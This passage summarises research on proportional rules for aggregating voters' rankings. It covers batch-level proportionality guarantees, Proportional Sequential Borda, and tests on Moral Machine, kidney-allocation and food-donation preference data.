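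No rule with fixed weights can also guarantee proportionality within every batch. If the town has only two applicants, any ranking gives one group nothing. Baharav and colleagues therefore consider a weaker standard. In each batch, they divide every group's agreement by its share of the population and take the lowest result. The average of these results over all batches must be at least 1. They prove that for any batch size of three or more, there are populations for which every fixed rule falls short, even when each group's entitlement is a whole number of pairs. Fixed rules fail because of batches whose items lie almost along a line, where opposed groups want nearly opposite rankings. The gap between this standard and the long-run one shrinks roughly with the square root of the batch size. Proportional Sequential Borda, an existing voting rule that adjusts the groups' weights as it ranks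 each batch, meets the standard when entitlements are whole numbers.

Baharav and colleagues tested five rules on the preferences of 137 people in the Moral Machine trolley experiment, 404 people who chose between kidney patients, and 19 people involved in a food-donation programme. On the original data, the voters largely agreed and the rules performed almost identically. The worst-served voter agreed with the collective ranking on about 81% of pairs in the Moral Machine data, 33% in the kidney data and 58% in the food data.

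To create more disagreement, they kept only the two features in each dataset on which voters differed most. For each rule, the next table gives the worst-served voter's agreement divided by her proportional share. A rule meets the criterion if this ratio is at least 1.

| Data | Arithmetic mean | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donation | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
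| Kidney | 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

The angular mean meets the criterion in all three cases and the arithmetic mean in only one. However, with 404 voters, the criterion entitles each voter to agreement on only 0.25% of pairs. The angular mean scores 3.3 in the kidney data, so one voter agrees with less than 1% of the ranking, compared with 19% under Proportional Sequential Borda. The criterion protects large groups that share a view, but gives very little protection to an individual with unusual preferences.

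Wojtowicz and colleagues also analysed choices about kidneys and food donations, and found that people's fitted preferences differed mostly in size rather than direction. They treat these sizes as strengths of preference, so a person whose fitted preferences are twice as large counts twice as much in the total. Baharav and colleagues discard the sizes and count everyone equally. The choices alone cannot show whether that person cares twice as much or answers twice as consistently.
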